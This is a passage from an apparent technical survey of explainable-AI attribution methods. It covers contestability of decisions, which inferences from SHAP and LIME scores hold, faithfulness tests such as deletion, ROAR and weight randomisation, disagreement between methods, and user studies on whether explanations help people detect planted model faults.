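An applicant seeking recourse accepts the decision and tries to get a better one next time, while an applicant contesting it argues that it was wrong. Suppose that, according to LIME, asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. That looks like a mistake, and the applicant might hope to use it to overturn a rejection.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show how little follows from such a conflict. They assume that the common-sense rule is correct, so the true chance of repayment never rises with the size of the loan. They also assume that LIME draws its copies from a small neighbourhood and varies each feature independently. Under these assumptions, if the surrogate's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the loan amount's term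 in the surrogate, the model must give a wrong probability somewhere in that neighbourhood. Otherwise, even this does not follow.

A model can misestimate the probabilities near an applicant and still make the right decision. In one of their examples, the true probability of repayment equals a feature *x* between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. The model's estimate rises as 2*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − 2*x*. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME fits the model perfectly and reports a slope of −2, although the true slope is +1. The model estimates a probability of 0.8, and the true probability is 0.6. Both are above 0.5, so the lender is right to approve this applicant and everyone within 0.1 of them.

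Freiesleben and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. If a larger loan is never safer, the tree must have decided wrongly about one of the two applications, but this does not show which, because the lender could argue that the tree should have rejected both.

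They propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself:

- Disagreement between equally good models. If 30% of them would approve the applicant and 70% would reject, a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of deciding wrongly. Should approval be correct, 70% of the models are wrong, and should rejection be correct, 30% are.
- Wrong data about the person. If the corrected values reverse the model's decision, the lender can defend the original decision only by doubting its own model.
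- Relevant facts that the model never received, such as dated drafts from a student whom a program has accused of cheating.

The first kind can miss errors, because models trained on the same data can all agree and all be wrong. It also gives only a chance of error, not proof. Unlike the LIME slope, though, it concerns this applicant. None of the three requires an attribution score, but people may need access to the model or its records. Some already have a legal right to that access.

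Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly argue that explanations such as "you would have got the loan if your income were 5,000 higher" are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, because the search for a small change may never involve the faulty entry. They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own, as do Freiesleben and colleagues. This amounts to the direct querying that Bilodeau and colleagues favour, with the affected person choosing the queries.

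### Associations and rankings

A high score does not establish that a feature is related to the outcome in the world, though readers take it as a sign that it is. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reviews proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods can give nonzero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model remove noise from another feature.

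Suppose one sensor measures a patient's fever plus the warmth of the room, and another measures only the room. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the readings are 3 and 2 degrees above normal, the model outputs a fever of 1 degree. With a baseline of zero for both, SHAP gives the sensors scores of 3 and −2. The −2 correctly reflects how the model uses the room reading, which it needs to isolate the fever, but a doctor would be wrong to infer that warm rooms protect against fever.

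Rankings need a check for sampling noise before anyone interprets them. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) provides tests for whether the top features and their order are correct with high probability. Users can apply the tests to scores they have already computed. A ranking that passes may still change when the developer retrains the model, especially if features are correlated. It also reflects only what the score measures, so in the two-feature example *x*₂ would rank above *x*₁ however many samples the user drew.

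### Which inferences hold

The table applies these results to conclusions that an assessor might draw from a score.

| Inference | Status | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The scores account for the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. | Licensed | True of exact SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores, by completeness |
| The model responds to this feature for at least some inputs. | Licensed | Follows from a nonzero marginal SHAP score without sampling error, though those inputs may never occur in use |
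| Raising this feature would raise the output. | Licensed under conditions | The model is linear and the reader allows for the feature's distance from its average, or the score is a gradient and the change is very small |
| This feature ranks above that one in this model. | Licensed under conditions | The lead is larger than the sampling noise, and "ranks above" means only what the method measures |
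| A retrained model would give the same ranking. | Licensed under conditions | Retrained models confirm it |
| The model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near this person. | Licensed under conditions | LIME's slope contradicts a rule that is in fact correct, the copies vary each feature independently, and the surrogate fits closely |
| A score of zero means that the model ignores the feature. | Not licensed | Opposite effects can cancel |
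| Changing the highest-scoring feature would change the prediction. | Not licensed | In the two-feature example, changing *x*₂ alone has no effect |
| A high-scoring feature is associated with the outcome. | Not licensed | It may be a suppressor |
| Scores that differ sharply between similar people are faulty. | Not licensed | Useful advice sometimes has to jump |
| This person's decision was wrong. | Not licensed | An error nearby is compatible with a correct decision |

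## Tests of whether attributions are faithful to the model

Assessors usually don't know the correct attribution, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Most of these tests involve changing the input, the training data or the network, then checking whether the attribution scores are consistent with the effect. Each test can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

### Removing the top features

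A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so its average over the steps should be low. An insertion test adds the features to a baseline in the same order, and a faithful ranking should produce a high average output.

SHAP ranks the words in the spam message in the order "winner", "free", "hello". Deleting them in that order takes the filter's score from 60 to 10, 0 and 0, an average of 3.3. Deleting "hello" first, then "free", then "winner" gives 60, 20 and 0, an average of 26.7. This deletion test uses only the order of the attribution scores, so it cannot distinguish SHAP's scores of 25 for "free" and 35 for "winner" from the 40 and 50 obtained by deleting each word on its own.

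Researchers working with text often use two related measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the top *k* words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For the spam message with *k* = 1, removing "winner" lowers the score by 50, and keeping only "winner" lowers it by 40. No single word gives a sufficiency better than 40, because the bonus needs two words, so a poor value can come from the model rather than the explanation.

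These tests also have to replace the removed features with something, which favors methods that use the same replacement. Suppose a model adds two features, which are 10 and 6 for one input and average 9 and 2 in the data. A method that replaces features with zero gives them scores of 10 and 6, while one that replaces them with their averages gives scores of 1 and 4, which reverses the ranking.

| Baseline used for the scores | Outputs when the test inserts zeros | Outputs when the test inserts averages |
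|---|---|---|
| Zero (removes the 10 first) | 6, 0 (average 3) | 15, 11 (average 13) |
| Averages (removes the 6 first) | 10, 0 (average 5) | 12, 11 (average 11.5) |

Each method gets the lower, and therefore better, score on the test that removes features the way the method does, although both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. In the experiments of *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), Kernel SHAP had the best or nearly the best results, but it also works by replacing features, which probably gave it some advantage.

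In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. On five datasets, they measured how quickly deleting features made the model uncertain. The version that fills in zeros did best, scoring 0.11 compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for the others (lower is better). If the test also replaced deleted features with zeros, that alone could explain the lead. The version that did best on the insertion test takes missing values only from background rows with particular model outputs, but it came sixth on deletion and was the least stable under small changes to the input. Results varied considerably between datasets, so small differences in the averages mean little.

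### Predicting the effect of a change

Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. As defined in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), it is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *I* is a random change to the input. If each word is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the predicted fall is the sum of the deleted words' scores. The table applies this to three explanations of the spam message, using the LIME scores from the halving weights.

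| Deleted words | Actual fall | SHAP (25 and 35) | LIME (30 and 40) | Single deletions (40 and 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 40 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| "winner" | 50 | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| both | 60 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| **Infidelity, all three changes** | | 150 | 100 | 300 |
| **Infidelity, one word at a time** | | 225 | 100 | 0 |
| **Infidelity, both words only** | | 0 | 100 | 900 |

Each explanation is the best under one choice of changes, so whoever designs the test can unintentionally decide which one wins. This problem extends beyond the filter. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of change. An assessor should therefore choose changes that resemble those that will occur in use.

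*Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes another measure, sensitivity-*n*, which removes random sets of *n* features and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in output. Because it uses a correlation, doubling every score doesn't change the result.

### Retraining after removal

Removing input features can lower a model's output because the features were important, or because the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify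 the photographs remained.

Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network before measuring accuracy:

1. Train a network and compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks on the altered training images.
4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other percentages.

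The more accuracy falls after the top-ranked features are removed, the better the attribution method scores. Hooker and colleagues checked this procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

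They then compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than a single gradient map. Two related methods, one that averages the squares of the noisy maps and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

One weakness of ROAR is that the retrained networks are not the network under review and can learn to use features that it ignored. Redundant features can also hide each other's importance, as they do when features are deleted one at a time. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* notes that ROAR measures which features matter to a model's accuracy, not to a particular prediction. ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five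 networks for each combination of method and percentage.

The test also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using a network to choose which half. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels at random and 28% when they removed one random rectangle, because a network can reconstruct a bird from scattered pixels much more easily than it can recover a missing head.

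Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about the network. A method can therefore rank higher just by producing smoother maps.

### Stability

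Stability tests change the input slightly and measure how much the scores change. A common version, called maximum sensitivity, takes the largest change in the scores for any input within a small distance *r* of the original:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

In this formula *x*′ is the nearby input, not a baseline. Like other stability measures, this one gives a perfect result when the scores never change, and dividing all the scores by ten makes the result ten times better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the change in the scores by the change in the model's output. This allows for some justified jumps in the explanation when the prediction changes, but the measure still does not test faithfulness.

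*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* finds that the right amount of smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful, as measured by lower maximum sensitivity and lower infidelity. The reduction in infidelity depends on which changes the test makes to the input.

### Scrambling the network

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each step, they compared the new map of pixel scores with the original.

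The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. An assessor who saw a crisp outline of a bird could mistake it for evidence that the network had found the bird, although the outline came from the photograph.

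For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of the bird remained visible because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input's shape shows even when the gradient is noise. The ranking of the absolute scores also stayed much the same. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

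In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were right on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so its output would look reasonable to anyone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

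Later researchers accepted that explanations should depend on the model, but disputed whether these tests measure that. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a correct map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. They created tasks where the two maps should differ, such as pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. On these pairs, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The experiments were small and judged mainly from example maps, but they show that failing on one task does not prove that a method ignores the model.

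Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent result because two random maps have nothing in common, so the test favours noisy methods, including the plain gradient. Second, scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake in the background, the scrambled network does not respond to it either, and a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after scrambling. In networks with skip connections, the output after scrambling one layer can even remain correlated with the original output.

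Several members of Binder's team had helped develop LRP, which does poorly on these tests, so they had an interest in the dispute. But their objection about noise is mathematical and does not depend on which method they prefer. It means that methods should not be ranked by how much their maps change. If a method's map stays the same when every weight is random, on a task where it ought to change, that is still strong evidence against the method.

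Whether an attribution method appears faithful can depend heavily on the test. Guided Backpropagation, for example, failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, passed those of Yona and Greenfeld, and did no better than random under ROAR. It clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test by Binder and colleagues, which replaced patches with blurred copies.

### Known answers and human highlights

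Researchers can generate data from a known rule and check whether attributions identify the features in that rule, as Hooker and colleagues did with their 16 features. However, the model may not use the same features as the rule that determines the label. If the data contain an exact copy of a feature in the rule, the model may use the copy, and a correct attribution to the copy would then be counted as an error. Yona and Greenfeld reduced this problem by designing tasks that a network could solve only by using the relevant object. Researchers can check more directly by planting a fault in the model and confirming that it affects the output.

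Several text datasets include passages that people highlighted as reasons for the correct label. Researchers often compare an explanation with these highlights using the F1 score, which combines the share of the explanation's words that people highlighted with the share of the highlighted words that the explanation includes. If people highlighted four words and the explanation's top four include three of them, F1 is 0.75.

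Comparing an explanation with the words people highlighted measures whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. For example, a faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" would disagree with people who highlighted arguments about religion, and that disagreement would alert an assessor to the fault. Choosing the method that agrees best with human highlights could therefore select one that hides such faults.

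### When methods disagree

An assessor might run several attribution methods and trust what they agree on instead of running these tests. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often the methods agree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction and 21 had often encountered disagreement. The data scientists mainly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared directly between methods.

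Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each feature to be in the same position. For example, the lists "income, age, debt" and "income, debt, savings" have a feature agreement of ⅔ and a rank agreement of ⅓. Two other measures also require the signs to match, and the last two compare rankings over a chosen set of features.

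The researchers applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on tabular data, news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, so sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement between methods.

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS risk scores, 7 features | rank correlation between pairs of methods | negative for several defendants in 10 of 15 pairs |
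| News articles, top 11 words | rank agreement | below 0.1 for most pairs |
| News articles, top 11 words | feature agreement, gradient and gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Photographs, super-pixels | rank correlation, LIME and Kernel SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixels | rank correlation, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

The news articles averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02 and a feature agreement of 0.25. The low rank agreement on news is therefore close to chance, while 0.61 is well above it. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average, so even a high feature agreement would be weak evidence of real agreement.

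Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different quantities. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad estimate slopes, while the other two estimate contributions relative to a baseline, so explanations from both pairs can be correct.

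In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS model. When participants saw a disagreement involving Kernel SHAP, they chose it 66.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. They often chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. The paper also reports that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or offered no way to resolve disagreements, but this much-quoted figure comes from only the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Two of the 14 proposed measuring faithfulness.

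*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different attribution methods give similar results. This could reduce confusion for users, but the GPT-2 experiments suggested that agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey note that a developer can also deliberately make a model's explanations look harmless while barely changing its predictions.

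### Comparisons on language classifiers

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared six methods on five models that classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. The table shows the results for the largest model on film reviews. Higher scores are better, except for robustness, where lower is better.

| Method | Agreement with people | Robustness | Consistency | Contrastivity |
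|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.54 |
| LRP | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0.989 | 0.94 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.301 | 0.980 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.037 | −0.975 | 0.36 |
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.04 |

Attention weights came first on two measures and last on the other two. Mersha and colleagues measure consistency by training pairs of models with different seeds and checking whether the explanations differ most on the texts where the attention weights differ most. Attention weights score almost perfectly on this measure because it compares them with themselves.

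Robustness is the average change in the attribution scores when the text changes slightly, so methods that produce small scores look more robust unless the scores are first put on a common scale. Contrastivity measures how much the important words differ between classes. But a model may use the word "wonderful" as evidence for a positive review and against a negative one, and a faithful explanation would highlight it for both, which lowers its contrastivity.

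None of the four measures tests whether the scores predict what the model does when the text changes. LIME's strong overall result therefore shows that its explanations were plausible and stable, not that they were faithful. In *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025) used the same four measures but replaced the other two gradient-based methods with Integrated Gradients. LIME again did well overall.

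*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents software that compares eight attribution methods on text classifiers. It measures faithfulness with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that partly mask words instead of deleting them. On film reviews, DeepLIFT scored best overall on faithfulness, SHAP on plausibility (agreement with human highlights), and Integrated Gradients on concentrating its scores on a few words. Mersha's team, also using film reviews, had found LIME well ahead of SHAP on plausibility. The two studies used different models, reviews and formulas, so even a plausibility ranking may not carry over to another study.

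### Toolkits and their formulas

Several free toolkits compute such measures automatically. In *XAI_EVALS*, Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025) describe Quantus as covering faithfulness, robustness and complexity but not agreement with human intuition. They also question whether results from OpenXAI, which relies on synthetic data, apply to real use. EvalxNLP is for text, and their own package, xai_evals, is for tables and images.

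Measures with the same name can differ between toolkits, and some do not match their descriptions. The paper on xai_evals defines faithfulness by multiplying the size of each score by the change in output when that feature changes, then averaging. Doubling every score doubles the faithfulness, although the explanation is no better. Its formula for monotonicity ignores the model's output and checks only whether neighbouring features have scores of the same sign, so the result can change when the columns of a table are rearranged. The paper also calls a high sufficiency value good, but its formula gives a value near zero when the top features alone reproduce the prediction. An assessor can catch such problems by running a toolkit on a model as simple as the spam filter, where the correct values are easy to work out by hand.

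## Whether attributions help people find faults before release

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if the assessor can read it and notice that something is wrong. Several research teams have tested whether people can do this, often by giving them a model with a known fault and asking whether they would release it. Early results were encouraging, but later studies, some of which included a comparison group without explanations, mostly found little or no benefit.

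### The favourable experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier. The original was more accurate on held-out posts, but the one retrained without many of the misleading words was more accurate on new web pages. The participants were online workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words per explanation, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose the retrained one, although they would have chosen the original if they had relied on held-out accuracy.

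The experiment had four settings with 100 people each. People chose correctly more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time, and more often with submodular pick than with random posts. But every group saw explanations, so the experiment does not show how many people would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data but did not notice the serious problems. That study used different participants and a different design, so the results are only roughly comparable.

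In a second experiment, online workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten workers each read explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, showed each new version to five more workers, and repeated the process until they had 250 versions. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the web pages existed. This is probably the strongest of the favourable results, because it measures the accuracy of the repaired classifiers rather than people's opinions of them. But no group tried to pick out bad words without LIME, for example from a list of the most common words in each class.

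In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations.

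| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Being asked the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious. The experiment also had no reliable classifier for comparison, so a student who would have distrusted any model after seeing its explanations counted as a success.

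### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs, including its mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted each network's outputs first without explanations and then with them.

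The researchers designed both tests so that the explanations would not reveal the answers. In one, the students studied explanations of 16 examples and then predicted the outputs for different inputs. In the other, they saw an explanation of one input and predicted the output for an edited version of it. Half of the outputs were correct and half were incorrect, so students could not do well just by guessing the true label.

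| Explanation | Change in accuracy, census data | Change in accuracy, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 points (±8.8) | +1.0 (±9.6) |
| Anchor, which gives a rule for when the prediction holds | +5.0 (±8.6) | +1.7 (±9.4) |
| LIME, Anchor and two other methods together | +0.3 (±10.3) | +3.8 (±11.1) |

Without explanations, the students were right about 71% of the time on the census data and 63% on the reviews. LIME on the census data was the only clear improvement among ten combinations of method and data. If none of the methods worked, the chance of at least one result this strong would be roughly 13%, assuming the ten comparisons are independent. The result is encouraging but needs repeating. The ranges for the other methods are too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

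LIME can fail to show which edits will change a prediction. In a review that called a film "bittersweet", changing three words switched the network's prediction from positive to negative. LIME had given each of those words a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so a student reading the explanation had no reason to expect the switch.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who gave higher ratings, or explanations that received them, went with more accurate guesses about the model's output. The combination of four methods was among the highest rated on both kinds of data, but it barely changed the students' accuracy on the census data. An organisation that chooses an explanation tool by asking its staff which one they like could easily choose one that doesn't help them.

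*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated part of this experiment with a machine-learning model in place of the students. After 16 training examples, the simulated user predicted 94.2% of outputs correctly with LIME and 82.3% without explanations. But it received an explanation of each input it was tested on, and LIME's weights can nearly reveal the output. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal had kept explained examples separate from test inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used the edited-input test for language models to compare attribution scores put into words with the models' own reasons.

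### Faults planted in image models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and maps of pixel scores. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings for a sound model and two of the four faulty ones.

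| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, the one whose top layer the researchers had scrambled, and the one tested on breeds absent from its training data, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps seem to have mattered only for the model that relied on the background, where most testers said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended that model. As in LIME's experiments, everyone saw explanations, so how much the maps contributed is uncertain.

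Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group that the dog-breed model might rely on spurious features and did not warn the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw only the model's predictions, and a further group used TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a user-defined concept, such as stripes. The table again shows median ratings out of 5.

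| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, which is fair if the explanation alone has to be enough to stop a release. But SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to a neutral 3, and an assessor who is unsure about a model may run more tests.

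Adebayo and colleagues also checked the maps directly. They trained a model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag to the training images of one age group so that the model would rely on it. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The plain gradient's maps scored 0.65 for this model and 0.56 for a sound model that ignored the tag. On dog photographs with a tag, they scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. An assessor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily have concluded that a sound model relied on it.

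The methods did worse when the spurious feature was a blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. If an image did not contain the spurious feature, its attribution map could not highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible feature to choose images that contain it and compute attributions for the class that the feature predicts in the training data. This advice only helps people confirm a suspicion they already have.

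*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting spurious features that nobody suspected. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of models with and without the fault. Someone assessing a single finished model usually has no version without the fault to compare it with, so differences between the explanations may be of little practical use.

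In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image network. One fault made the network label almost any photograph containing a small smiley face as "bullfrog". The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on images with such patches and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The test had no human participants, but people could hardly have used a map to find a patch that it did not show.

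The test was also easier than a real assessment, because the images already contained the patch. Casper and colleagues point out that someone with such images could learn as much from the network's classifications as from an attribution map. A tester who saw the network label a wallet with a green star on it "orangutan" would know that something was wrong without a map. For faults that do not appear in the available data, they tested seven methods that generate new images to trigger a chosen output. These methods were more useful despite having less information, but they still need much improvement.

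### How data scientists read the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP and six used charts from a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers asked a question about each of six problems they had prepared, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer as a success.

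| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The training data were from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty errors were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Many high earners had a made-up age of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

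Kaur and colleagues report that people noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. The two that most people noticed could be found with little help from the charts. The other four were hidden in particular columns, and people noticed them in only 11 of 44 chances, an average of one per person, even though the questions directed them to the right columns.

The made-up ages should have been the easiest of the four faults to see, because they produced a spike at 38 in the chart for age. One participant read the spike as a finding about income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, the data scientists rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Participants missed faults while using the tools, but the study had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the tools helped or hindered them.

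The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts lowered people's confidence in the model but not their ratings of its readiness for deployment. About two thirds of all respondents gave the model a favourable deployment rating, and only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation represented. People with more experience of machine learning tended to give lower deployment ratings, so who assesses a model may matter as much as which tool they use.

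### Decisions with and without Shapley scores

The study of eight Shapley variants by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested them on people. Thirty-seven participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases involving payment fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the model's risk score and the person's or transaction's data, and decided whether the case was a risk. Most cases also came with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores and a short written reason for each. The rest had no explanation. The researchers assigned the versions at random.

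None of the eight variants measurably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by between 0.76 and 1.19, and chance could explain all of these differences. The 95% range for the best variant is about 0.8 to 1.7. For someone who is right 80% of the time without explanations, that means an accuracy between 76% and 87% with them. The study therefore rules out a very large benefit from this variant but not a moderate one.

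Some variants did make people more confident. Conditional filling multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58, and a fixed baseline of average values multiplied them by 1.49. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, or relying too readily on a machine's advice. The results are consistent with this but don't directly show harm, because accuracy did not measurably fall as confidence rose.

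Automatic metrics were poor predictors of what people found helpful. The variant that fills in zeros had the best deletion score, but participants found it the least clear. Participants were also less confident when explanations concentrated their scores on a few features, although designers often assume shorter explanations are easier to use.

The participants judged individual cases, which is different from deciding whether a model is fit for release. A reviewer who would miss a fault in one case may easily see it when the same odd feature ranks first in fifty. The study is more relevant to organisations that plan to rely on staff using SHAP charts to catch a model's errors after release.

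### Why some faults come to light

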